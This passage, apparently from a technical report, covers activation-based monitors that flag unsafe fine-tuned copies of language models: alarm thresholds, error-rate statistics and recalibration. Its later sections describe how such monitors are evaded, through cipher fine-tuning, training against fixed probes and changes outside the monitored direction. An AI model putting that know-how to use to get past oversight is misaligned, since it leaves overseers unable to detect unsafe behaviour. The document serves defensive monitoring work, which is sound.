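The model complies 0.03% of the time at a projection of 8, 1.8% at 6, and 50% at 4. The same shift can therefore be harmless in a parent model that refuses firmly and serious in one that is close to complying. This may be why direct requests had a 0% success rate under every system prompt that Park and colleagues tried, while the success rates of jailbreaks, which bring the model closer to complying, varied widely across prompts.

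With a curve like this, the previous section's two ways of reaching an average shift of −1.5 lead to very different compliance rates. If the projections of all 100 reading prompts fall from 8 to 6.5, the model complies with about 0.7% of them. If 25 prompts fall from 8 to 2 and the rest stay at 8, it complies with about 25%. The share of prompts below a threshold set on the parent would distinguish these two copies. Fine-tuning can also move the curve itself by changing later layers, as in copies E and F, and then no summary of the projections at the monitored layer is enough to predict compliance.

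A shared offset affects the shift and the gap differently. The cheerful greeting in the previous section lowers the projection on every prompt. If projections instead rise on every prompt, but more on harmless ones, this could explain a reduced gap in a very cautious model. Suppose a parent's averages are 8 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones, while the copy's are 10 and 6.4. The copy has kept 60% of its gap, about the same as Mistral with supervised replay, but its shift on harmful prompts is +2. A monitor based on the gap would raise an alarm about this model even though it refuses more, while a monitor based on the shift would not. Kaya's comparison has the opposite limitation because it uses the shift on harmful prompts. Some versions whose projections fell without a change in behaviour may have had the same fall on harmless prompts.

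### Testing the link on customers' models

A provider can measure the missing correlation between projection shift and harmful compliance by fine-tuning copies of one parent model on many kinds of customer data. The number of copies matters more than the number of checkpoints. If the observed correlation is 0.6, the 95% interval is about 0.31 to 0.79 with 30 independent copies and 0.46 to 0.71 with 100. Copies trained on nearly the same data add less information. The provider should also fit the relation on some kinds of data and test it on others, because a new customer may use a kind of training that none of the earlier copies had.

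A few copies trained on harmful examples can produce a high overall correlation even when the score doesn't track compliance among ordinary copies. Suppose 20 copies with ordinary training data have scores around 1 and compliance rates around 10%, with no relation between the two. Adding five copies trained on harmful examples, with scores of 5 and compliance rates of 90%, can raise the overall correlation to about 0.96. The score separates the two groups, which is useful for catching deliberate attacks, but it can't distinguish an ordinary copy that complies with 5% of harmful requests from one that complies with 15%. The provider should therefore report the correlation among ordinary copies separately.

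## Setting the alarm threshold

A provider that runs a monitor has to decide which scores raise an alarm, even though the link between projection shifts and harmful compliance is unsettled. It can set a null-based limit using only copies of the model that it knows to be safe, and flag any copy whose score would be unusual among them. Or it can set a fitted limit by using both safe and unsafe copies to predict the rate of harmful compliance from the score, and flag any copy whose predicted rate is too high.

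### A limit from safe copies

A null-based limit takes four steps:

1. Fine-tune reference copies on harmless data like the customers', and keep those whose harmful compliance has not changed. Their scores form the benign null.
2. Run the monitor on each reference copy and record its score.
3. Set the limit, for instance at the mean of these scores plus two standard deviations.
4. Flag any customer's copy that scores above the limit.

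Suppose ten safe copies score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.183, so the limit, two standard deviations above the mean, is 0.87.

If the limit is the mean plus two standard deviations of safe copies' scores, and those scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of safe copies exceed it. This assumes that the provider knows the true mean and standard deviation. If it estimates them from ten copies, a new safe copy has a 4.4% chance of exceeding the limit, averaged over possible samples of ten. With five copies, the chance is 7%. A long upper tail also raises the rate. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, 5% of safe copies exceed the limit even when the provider knows the mean and standard deviation exactly. Such a tail is plausible because many fine-tuning jobs may change the model only slightly while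 a few change it a lot.

The provider can set the limit at the highest score among its ten safe copies, which is 0.8 in the example. This requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution. A new safe copy from the same population is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven, so it has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring above the limit. With 99 safe copies, the chance is 1 in 100. However, a single safe copy with an unusually high score can raise the limit and let unsafe copies through.

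A null-based limit can be set without any unsafe copies, but setting it this way leaves the miss rate unknown. In the example, the monitor would catch nearly all unsafe copies if they typically scored 3, but would miss most of them if they typically scored 0.7.

#### CANARY

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) uses a null-based limit to detect fine-tuned models whose training data contained some harmful examples. It takes 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts and, for each one, subtracts the original model's activation at a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's. It then passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and removes the features that mostly reflect style, such as formatting and punctuation. The squared length of the remaining vector is the prompt's score. The alarm sounds if the average score is more than two standard deviations above the mean for clean fine-tunes.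 Unlike a projection shift, this score has no sign, so it measures how far the activations have moved but not whether they have moved towards compliance.

In the main test, Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B on medical advice that was 1% to 20% harmful. The AUROC was 1.000 at every level. Fine-tuning on harmless legal text or random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so the score was not just responding to any change in the training data.

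The paper doesn't state how many training runs it used, which makes its perfect AUROC less conclusive. At 1% contamination, the contaminated and clean scores differed by 3.28 standard deviations. If both sets of scores were normal with equal spread, this difference would give an AUROC of 0.99, and a limit at two standard deviations would miss about 10% of the contaminated models. The reported AUROC and detection rate, both 1.000, may therefore partly reflect a small sample. The difference was only slightly larger at 20% contamination (3.67), which is odd if the score measures how much harmful content the model has absorbed. The paper derives its false-alarm rate of below 2.5% from the choice of two standard deviations ("by construction"), not from a count of false alarms.

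Parekh tried four models, the largest of which had 2 billion parameters. The AUROC was at least 0.95 on three of them but about 0.82 on SmolLM2 1.7B, because the scores of clean fine-tunes varied much more on that model. When Qwen was fine-tuned with a very small low-rank adapter (rank 4), the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.86, which is a concern for providers whose customers use adapters.

CANARY's labels also describe the training data, not the model's behaviour. Parekh found no harmful behaviour in the replies of models whose training data was less than 7.5% contaminated, even with a method that exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning. A provider that defines an unsafe copy by its compliance rate would have to count an alarm about such a model as false, although it might still want to know that the data was contaminated.

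### A limit on predicted compliance

A fitted limit needs copies whose compliance rates range from low to high:

1. Fine-tune copies on both harmless and harmful data.
2. Measure each copy's monitor score and its harmful compliance rate.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the rate from the score.
4. Choose a limit for the predicted rate by testing the curve on runs that were not used to fit it.
5. Flag any customer's copy whose predicted rate is above the limit.

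If there is a single score and the curve always rises, this procedure is equivalent to setting a limit on the score. For example, if the predicted rate is 1% plus 4% for each unit of score, a 5% limit on the rate flags every copy that scores above 1. The procedure is more useful when the provider has several readings, such as the shifts on harmful and on harmless prompts, because the curve can combine them into one predicted rate.

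The alarm threshold for the predicted compliance rate can be lower than the rate that defines an unsafe copy. Noisy scores pull predictions towards the average, so a copy that complies with 8% of harmful requests might have a predicted rate of only 4%. A provider that considers copies unsafe above 5% could flag those with a predicted rate of 3% or more, which would miss fewer unsafe copies but raise more false alarms.

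The unsafe runs are the hardest to supply. Varying the share of harmful examples in the training data gives copies with intermediate compliance rates, which the curve needs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* varies the share in this way because doing so shows how much harmful data is needed to make a change detectable, and can reveal sudden jumps that testing a single share would miss. The provider also needs copies that became unsafe through harmless data, since most of its customers have no bad intentions.

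The miss rate the provider measures on these runs applies only to copies similar to those tested, and the estimate is imprecise when the sample is small. In the earlier example, the monitor missed 4 of 20 unsafe copies, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 44% for the miss rate.

### The trait-space monitor

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a fitted limit. Its monitor predicts emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Emergent misalignment differs from compliance with harmful requests, so the monitor's error rates do not carry over to a refusal monitor, but the method would work the same way.

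The monitor uses seven directions, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find each direction, the researchers wrote five system prompts that express the trait and five that contradict it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. The direction is the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last input token. For each model, the researchers chose the layer where adding the directions changed its replies most without making them incoherent.

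At each checkpoint, the monitor records the model's activations on 115 neutral prompts, such as questions about favourite music or how neural networks learn. It projects the average activation onto the seven directions, subtracts the starting model's projections and divides by the length of the starting model's average activation. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then predicts the rate of misaligned replies from these seven numbers.

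To measure the actual rate, the researchers asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o graded the replies from 0 to 100 for alignment. After discarding refusals, code and incoherent text, they labelled a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the remaining replies scored below 30. The monitor raised an alarm if the predicted share exceeded 6%. When all 72 replies are counted, a single reply separates a safe checkpoint (four replies below 30, or 5.6%) from a dangerous one (five, or 6.9%), so labels near the limit are noisy.

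The 6% threshold was chosen using only the calibration runs, by fitting the forest to runs from two random seeds and testing it on runs from the third. A 5% threshold did slightly better on a measure that weights precision more heavily, but its miss rate was 16.0%, compared with 8.4% for the 6% threshold.

#### Results on new datasets

Nghiem and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted one forest per model to 48 runs on four datasets, then tested the forests on 36 runs on three other datasets. Each run had 13 checkpoints, ten training steps apart, which gave 468 test checkpoints. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989.

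The table compares this with simpler inputs. The dominant axis is the combination of the seven traits along which fine-tuning moved the models most. The "evil" direction follows the method of *Persona Vectors*. Ridge regression is a linear fit that penalises large coefficients.

| Input | Fit | Misses | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
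| Seven trait directions | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Dominant axis | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" direction | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" direction | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
| Total distance moved | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The dominant axis and the ridge fit on the "evil" direction have the same AUROC, but one misses five times as many dangerous checkpoints as the other, which raises five times as many false alarms.

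The choice of directions also mattered. Seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. A single well-chosen direction may be enough, since a forest that used only honesty missed 2.8%, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for that version. The most useful traits also differed between models, with honesty ranking first for Mistral but sixth of seven for Llama and Qwen. None of these comparisons includes a refusal direction.

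#### The matched harmless and harmful runs

A monitor might detect only that fine-tuning has changed the model a lot. To test this, the researchers took a dataset of replies that encourage reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious reply to each prompt. They then trained each model on one version or the other, with the same settings.

The harmful versions gave misaligned replies 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, depending on the model, and the harmless versions less than 0.5% of the time. In Llama, the harmless training moved the model 72% as far as the harmful training, but the monitor's predicted rate was 21% as high. In Qwen, the figures were 65% and 39%. Without refitting, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints (6.2%) and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones (0.9%).

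This is good evidence that the monitor responds to the content of the training data as well as to the amount of change. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where the monitor missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints and flagged only one of the three harmful runs at the final checkpoint. Qwen's misaligned rates were close to the 6% limit, where the labels and predictions are least reliable.

#### Timing

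Of the 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous at some point. In four of these, the monitor's first alarm came before the measured rate of harmful compliance crossed 6%. In 16 it came at the same checkpoint, and in four it came later. On average the alarm was 0.4 training steps early, which is negligible when checkpoints are ten steps apart. Using the monitor to decide when to run the behavioural test takes less compute, but it gives little advance warning. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were early rather than entirely wrong.

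#### Dependence on the calibration runs

The low miss rate depended on fitting the forests on suitable unsafe runs. Two of the three test datasets contain harmful advice, and so does one of the four calibration datasets, a set of bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues fitted the forests without the medical dataset and tested them on it, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

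In a further test, they removed all advice datasets from the calibration data and tested the monitor on advice. It missed 68.0% of the dangerous checkpoints, compared with 7.6% when the fit included the reckless-sports runs. The remaining data contained 65 dangerous checkpoints for Mistral, three for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma. The monitor missed 1.9% of the dangerous advice checkpoints for Mistral and all of them for the other three models. The unsafe runs in the calibration data therefore don't have to match the customer's subject, but there have to be enough of them for each parent model.

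#### What happened when conditions changed

The next table shows the miss rates of the seven-direction forest when the researchers changed something after calibration.

| Change | Misses, original settings | Misses after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapters to full fine-tuning | 21.7% | 8.9% with a lower limit |
| Four smaller models to Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 16.4% after refitting |
| Four smaller models to Phi-4 14B | 0% | 0% after refitting |
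| Reworded system prompts for the directions | 8.8% | 4.6% with a lower limit |
| Start from an already misaligned model | 100% | No reliable setting |

With full fine-tuning, the AUROC was still 0.93 and there were no false alarms, so the main problem was the alarm threshold. Movement along the dominant axis had built up over about 60 steps with adapters but reached its full size within ten steps of full fine-tuning, and the forest's predictions were too low. A second type of regression gave nearly the same miss rate, 21.5%. The researchers chose the lower threshold using the test labels, so 8.9% is better than a provider could expect in practice.

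A forest fitted to the four smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of Qwen2.5 14B, while a ridge regression fitted to the same data missed 34.5%. A more flexible fit can follow the calibration data more closely but may be less reliable on a new model.

Longer training on harmless data caused false alarms. When the researchers trained the models on 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples for 626 steps, an alarm that used only the dominant axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints, even though the misaligned rate stayed below 6%. They then added a long harmless run to the calibration data and gave the alarm the number of training steps as an input. This reduced false alarms to zero for three models and 2.8% for Gemma, and the alarm still caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long harmful runs. A provider whose customers train for different lengths should therefore include long harmless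 runs among its reference copies.

#### Why these are not error rates for harmful compliance

The 72 questions mostly invite the model to talk, for example by saying the user is bored or asking what it would wish for. They don't test whether it will help with a crime. Dropping refusals also makes the misaligned rate depend on how many questions the model refuses. If a model refuses 36 of the 72 questions and gives three misaligned replies, its rate is 3/36, or 8.3%, and the checkpoint counts as dangerous. If it had given harmless answers to those 36 questions, the rate would be 3/72, or 4.2%.

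One of the calibration datasets pairs some harmful requests with compliant replies, and training on such pairs can remove refusals. No Qwen or Gemma checkpoint trained on this dataset had a misaligned rate above 6%, so the forests for these models learned to treat such checkpoints as safe, whether or not the checkpoints had begun to comply with harmful requests. To adapt the method, a provider would have to replace the misaligned rate with the harmful compliance rate, refit the curve to its own monitor's readings, and remeasure the error rates.

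### How many runs a low false-alarm rate requires

The 468 test checkpoints come from 36 runs, and only the runs are independent of each other. Nghiem and colleagues therefore resample whole runs when they compute their confidence intervals.

Of the 36 runs, 12 stayed safe throughout, and the monitor never flagged any of them. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate of $p$ per run, the chance that it raises no alarm in $m$ independent safe runs is $(1-p)^m$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

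$$(1-p)^m = 0.05, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}.$$

For 12 runs, the bound is 22%. A monitor that wrongly flagged one safe run in five would still have a 7% chance of raising no alarm in 12 safe runs. Treating the 156 checkpoints in these runs as independent would give a bound of 1.9%, which is far too low.

The false-alarm rate for real customers may exceed even 22%, because all 12 runs used the same dataset of number sequences. It was designed to cause emergent misalignment, but it did not do so in these models and changed their activations very little. The matched experiment adds 12 harmless runs, and the monitor flagged none of them at the final checkpoint. For an alarm that checks only the finished model, all 24 runs together lower the bound to about 12%, but they still cover only two datasets.

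The next table gives the number of independent safe runs needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below a given level.

| Upper bound on the false-alarm rate | Runs needed with no alarms | Runs needed with one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The provider can use the same numbers to set a limit. If it sets the limit at the highest score among 299 safe copies, it can be 95% confident that the monitor will flag at most 1% of further safe copies from the same population. With 473 safe copies, it can use the second-highest score and keep the same guarantee, so one unusually high score does not set the limit. A limit at the mean plus two standard deviations does not have this guarantee, and the provider would have to test it on safe copies it did not use to calculate the limit.

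Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies this rule to monitors for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The monitor abstains if it has too few safe cases to support any limit. One test had only 23 independent safe cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% bound. Gao therefore set no limit, although the monitor's AUROC was 0.874, and did not report the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

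Another of these tests shows why the bound depends on the population. Gao set thresholds for two monitors to keep false alarms below 10%, but the rates on the test cases were 18.7% and 20.0%. A related monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe action.

Checking the reference copies also requires many judged replies. At the 1,700 or more requests per copy suggested earlier, 299 copies would need over 500,000 judged replies, and 59 copies would need about 100,000. A provider may reasonably start with a 5% bound and add reference copies over time.

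The same formula applies to misses. The trait-space monitor raised an alarm at least once during each of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, so the 95% upper bound on its miss rate per run is about 12%. These runs came from two datasets, both of harmful advice.

### Repeated and multiple readings

If a provider checks several checkpoints of one run, each check is another chance for a false alarm. With 13 independent checks and a false-alarm rate of 2% at each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe run is

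$$1 - (1-0.02)^{13} = 0.23.$$

Real checkpoints are correlated, so the chance of at least one false alarm across the 13 checks will usually be lower than the formula gives. It would be 2% if all the checks always gave the same result, and it could reach at most 26%, if false alarms never coincided. The formula alone isn't enough to determine where a monitor falls in this range.

The provider can measure the rate directly by scoring every safe reference run at all 13 checkpoints, keeping only each run's highest score, and setting the limit from these maxima as before. Runs with more checkpoints have more chances to exceed the limit, so the reference runs should have as many checkpoints as the customers' runs. The provider can also require two consecutive scores above the limit, which removes isolated false alarms but delays real ones by a checkpoint. If the provider only needs to decide whether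 to release the finished model, it can score the final checkpoint alone and avoid the extra false alarms from repeated checks.

The threshold needs the same correction when the provider scans several layers and token positions. Suppose the provider takes ten readings from each copy and flags the copy if any reading is more than two standard deviations below the mean for safe copies. If the readings were independent and normal, about 21% of safe copies would be flagged. Raising the limit to about 2.8 standard deviations would bring this back to 2.3%, the rate for a single reading. Neighbouring layers give similar readings, so the right limit is probably between 2 and 2.8, and the provider can estimate it from the largest drops in the safe copies. The same approach works for readings from several harm categories.

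Repeated submissions make it more likely that an unsafe model will pass. If the monitor misses an unsafe model 20% of the time and a customer submits five unsafe versions of the same job, the chance that at least one passes is 67%, assuming the results are independent. The provider should therefore keep a record of past alarms for each customer and dataset.

### When to recalibrate

After a model is changed, a monitor can still rank cases well even though its alarm threshold has become badly wrong. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from a model's activations and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later version, leaving the classifier and threshold unchanged. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 such comparisons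 and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC, which measures ranking quality, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison.

A uniform shift in the scores could raise the false-alarm rate without changing the AUROC. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33, which flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1, the same threshold flags about 9% of harmless prompts. The AUROC stays the same because the scores of harmful prompts also rise by 1.

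A downward shift in scores is more dangerous. When Shire and Kim replaced version 0.1 of Mistral's 7B chat model with version 0.2, the share of harmful prompts above the alarm threshold fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. False alarms fell too, so a provider that tracked only false alarms might have mistaken the change for an improvement.

Shire and Kim restored the intended false-alarm rate without new labels by scoring stored harmless prompts with the new model and recalculating the alarm threshold. In the nine comparisons of their first set, the average rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. They also tested a quicker check that estimates the new false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores. It detected 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on the AUROC detected 2%.

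The provider has to recalibrate a refusal-direction monitor for a new parent model, because the monitor's limit applies to fine-tuned copies and the stored reference copies all come from the old parent. This means computing a new direction, fine-tuning reference copies from the new parent and measuring their compliance. The provider can reuse the training data and the prompts.

Fine-tuning can also make an existing monitor unreliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of two chat models and applied them unchanged after the models had been modified. The AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after training with low-rank adapters, but in only about 2% of cases after quantization. The classifiers closest to a refusal monitor, which separate safe XSTest prompts from unsafe ones, were the most stable, with such a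 drop in 7.9% of cases. Their stability is encouraging, but AUROC measures only how well a classifier ranks prompts, so it doesn't show that the old alarm threshold still works. Duan recommends checking activation monitors after any fine-tuning by default.

Based on these results, a provider should recalibrate when any of the following changes:

- the parent model, including a minor version update;
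- the training method, such as a move from adapters to full fine-tuning, or a large change in adapter size, learning rate or length of training;
- the extraction or reading prompts, the chat template, the layer, the token position or the numerical precision;
- the kinds of data that customers submit;
- the judge, the benchmark or the compliance rate that defines an unsafe copy.

If only the judge or the definition of unsafe has changed, the provider can keep the stored projections and relabel the copies. For the other changes, it needs new projections and sometimes new copies.

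A small test can quickly show that an alarm threshold has failed. If the false-alarm rate is still 2%, the chance of three or more alarms among 20 new safe copies is less than 1%, so three alarms are a strong reason to recalibrate. Seeing no alarms is much weaker evidence that the threshold still works, because zero alarms in 20 copies is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%.

The provider should also run the full behavioural test on a random sample of customers' copies, including copies the monitor passed. If it tests only flagged copies, it will never find the unsafe ones the monitor misses, and any curve it refits will be based only on copies with unusually high scores.

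## What a normal reading cannot rule out

An attacker can't change how often safe copies set off the monitor's alarm, so an alarm is always a good reason to test a model further. The miss rate is less dependable, because a customer who removes refusals on purpose may do so in a way the provider never tried.

In the earlier example of 200 copies, 20 of them unsafe, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% passes 175 copies, of which 4 are unsafe. Passing therefore lowers the chance that a copy is unsafe from 10% to 2.3%. Now suppose that 10 of the unsafe copies come from customers who have made sure that the monitor reads normal. The monitor passes all 10, so a normal reading is no evidence that these customers' copies are safe. It also passes 2 of the other 10 unsafe copies, so 12 of the 183 copies it passes are unsafe, or 6.6%.

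People can train a model to behave harmfully while a monitor they know about reads normal. A customer who can only upload data and choose a few settings presumably has less ability to do this than one who trains the weights and uploads them.

### One coordinate among thousands

An activation in Llama-2 7B consists of 4,096 numbers, and the projection reduces them to one. If the axes are rotated so that one lies along the refusal direction, the projection is the coordinate on that axis. A normal reading means that this coordinate has barely changed, but the other 4,095 can have any values.

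Suppose an activation has length 40 and a projection of 8 onto the refusal direction. Its component at right angles to that direction has length √(40² − 8²), or about 39.2. Reversing that component would move the activation by about 78 units without changing its length or projection. Fine-tuning is unlikely to do anything so extreme, but later layers use all the coordinates, so much smaller changes at right angles can affect behaviour.

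This can happen without an attacker, as the comparison of differently trained models showed. A model can also recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that this recognition survived training on compliant replies. The reading also covers only the prompts the provider chose. If a model behaves harmfully only when a request contains a particular phrase, its readings on every other request can be both normal and accurate.

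### Fixed and refitted probes

Some of the best evidence on how far a monitor's reading can diverge from a model's behaviour comes from attempts to make models safer. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, sums the results and compares the total with a cut-off, so it works much like a projection with an alarm threshold.

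*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an ICML 2026 paper, used harmfulness probes as a training signal. The researchers started with chat models that had lost their refusals or never had any, and trained them to produce activations that a probe classified as harmless. With a fixed probe, the models learned to do this, but their replies remained largely harmful. Refitting the probe to the changing model during training reduced harmful compliance substantially, with a modest loss of usefulness.

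*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports the same kind of experiment in more detail, on Mistral 7B and a Llama 3 8B without its refusal direction. With fixed probes, both models' average StrongREJECT scores, which range from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 on 100 JailbreakBench requests. The activations for harmful and harmless text had moved together past the probe's cut-off but were still easy to tell apart. Refitted probes followed the change, and their weights turned by up to about 90° from the originals.

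These probes read the tokens of the reply at one layer, while a refusal-direction monitor reads the token before the reply, so the experiments don't measure the monitor's miss rate. A monitor that also records the shift on harmless prompts would probably detect a shift that affects both harmful and harmless text. More generally, if a provider trains a model to improve some score, it needs an independent measurement to check whether the model's behaviour has improved too.

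The models trained with refitted probes were safer, but at the checkpoints the researchers selected, at most 1% of their replies to harmful requests were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies, particularly from Mistral, were incoherent, which accounts for some of the reduction in harm.

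Removing the refusal direction from these models changed their StrongREJECT scores by between −0.03 and +0.07. Removing it from the ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model raised that model's score from 0.09 to 0.76. The safety of these models therefore seems to depend little on that direction, and a refusal-direction monitor could easily give misleading readings for them.

*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) instead uses a classifier to estimate from activations whether a training example has harmful intent, then constrains the riskier updates to keep the model close to a safe reference version. The paper reports lower attack success rates than ordinary fine-tuning across several model families. Only a provider that runs the training itself can use this method.

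### Probes trained across many fine-tuned models

A customer can fine-tune a model to answer harmful requests written in a private code while still refusing the same requests in plain English. A monitor that uses English prompts would then give a normal reading, which would be accurate for English requests but wouldn't measure how the model responds to encoded ones.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests a probe meant for this problem. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B separately on harmless datasets and on several ciphers. They then pooled activations from eight of the resulting models, four trained on harmless data and four on ciphers, and trained one linear probe on them. The activations come from layer 32 at the last token of the input. Because they are pooled, the probe has to rely on a pattern that holds across fine-tuned models, whereas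 a refusal direction comes from the parent model alone.

The table shows the share of encoded harmful requests that each method detected, for three ciphers the probe was not trained on. The researchers told both the Claude model and the fine-tuned model to look out for encoded messages.

| Cipher | Probe | Claude model | Fine-tuned model judging itself | OpenAI's moderation filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
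| New letter substitution | 96.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Message hidden in poetry | 99.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 0.2% |
| Keyed Polybius square | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |

The probe was the only method that did well on all three, although the Claude model beat it on two. Its accuracy was at least 99.6% on the harmless fine-tunes, including three that were new to it. A probe trained only on plain text generalised poorly to ciphers, but adding one cipher family to the training data improved it greatly. Refusal-direction monitors may have the same weakness, because they normally take their direction from plain-text prompts.

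However, the test of generalisation was fairly easy, because the probe's training included a close relative of the poetry cipher, and the paper describes the Polybius square, its example of an unseen family, as another simple substitution cipher. More seriously, every test request to a cipher-trained model was harmful, because the researchers did not define harmless use of these models. A probe that recognised encoded text of any kind would therefore have scored just as well. Such a probe could still be useful to a provider with few customers who need codes, but the scores do not prove that the tested probe detects harm. The researchers also did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

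This probe runs while customers use the model, so it covers their real requests. It needs little computation per request. Most of the work is in building a collection of harmful and harmless fine-tuned models, which the provider would probably have to repeat for each new parent model.

### What each safeguard adds

#### Recomputing the direction

Running the extraction set through the copy takes 256 forward passes, 128 for each kind of prompt. A large rotation, like the one after harmful training in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, is a reason to test the copy's replies.

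A normal result is much less informative. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, newly fitted probes separated harmful from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.90 both in the Llama model that was still largely harmful and in the safer model trained with refitted probes. The AUROC was 0.89 before either kind of training. A LessWrong post, *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, found an AUROC of about 0.9 even near the start of a model's original training, probably because a few telling words were enough to separate the two classes. Although refitting a probe during training helped to change behaviour, a probe refitted afterwards mainly shows that the two kinds of text are still distinguishable.

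#### Undisclosed reading prompts

Keeping the reading prompts secret makes it harder for a customer to prepare a model for those particular requests. Secrecy takes little compute, but the provider has to write new prompts, replace them if they leak, and handle complaints from customers who can't see what their model failed on. It protects the direction less well than the prompts, because other prompts of the same kind give similar directions.

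Secret prompts are a plausible safeguard, but no study described here has tested them against a customer who is trying to pass. The nearest evidence comes from Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They trained Gemma 3 1B on toxic comments with a penalty on one probe's toxicity score, then compared that probe with two others fitted to separate data and kept out of training. The AUROC was 0.942 for the probe used in training, 0.947 for the held-out probes and 0.973 for newly fitted ones. The held-out probes thus had no clear advantage, but the results are noisy and come from a single run, and the training was meant to reduce toxicity, not to hide it.

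#### Several layers and directions

Additional readings have few drawbacks apart from requiring the stricter threshold described earlier, but they cover only a small part of the space. Reading ten directions at one layer leaves 4,086 of the 4,096 dimensions unmeasured.

Researchers have tested extra directions more than extra layers. Fixed sets of 16 probes at one layer failed as a training signal much as single probes did. When Wehner and Fritz used ten probes in turn, the toxicity rate was 35%, the same as with one probe and slightly below the 38% without a penalty.

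The cipher study suggests that a monitor could read more directions. The researchers repeatedly fitted a probe and removed the information it used, and detection stayed nearly intact for about 100 directions. But these directions may not control refusal. In the study's printed examples, a strong push either way along the first direction broke the model's refusal, so the size of the push may have mattered more than what the direction represents. Reading more layers and directions probably catches more accidental damage, but nobody has shown that it stops a determined customer.

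#### Inspecting the training data

Inspecting the training data provides evidence separate from the activations, so a model with normal activations can still fail this check. Inspection can also uncover the trigger phrase or code that a tester needs to bring out harmful behaviour. It requires time to read the data or calls to another model, and some customers will object to sharing confidential data.

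Simple filters are weak against disguised data, as the moderation results in the table suggest. Careful inspection of the data does better but still misses most such attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI auditor on eight attacks chosen to get past content filters. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the auditor detected 23.1% of them from the data alone, 19.4% from replies to a standard benchmark alone, and 56.2% with all its tools. Inspection also can't reliably find ordinary-looking data that weaken refusals by accident.

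#### Sampling replies

Only a model's replies show directly what it does, which is another reason to test passed copies at random, as recommended earlier. These tests are the most expensive safeguard per copy, and standard requests can reveal little about a disguised attack, as the 19.4% detection rate shows. A better test uses requests in the customer's own format, with any codes or unusual phrases found in the training data. Egler and colleagues confirmed that some of their attacks appeared only in response to such requests.

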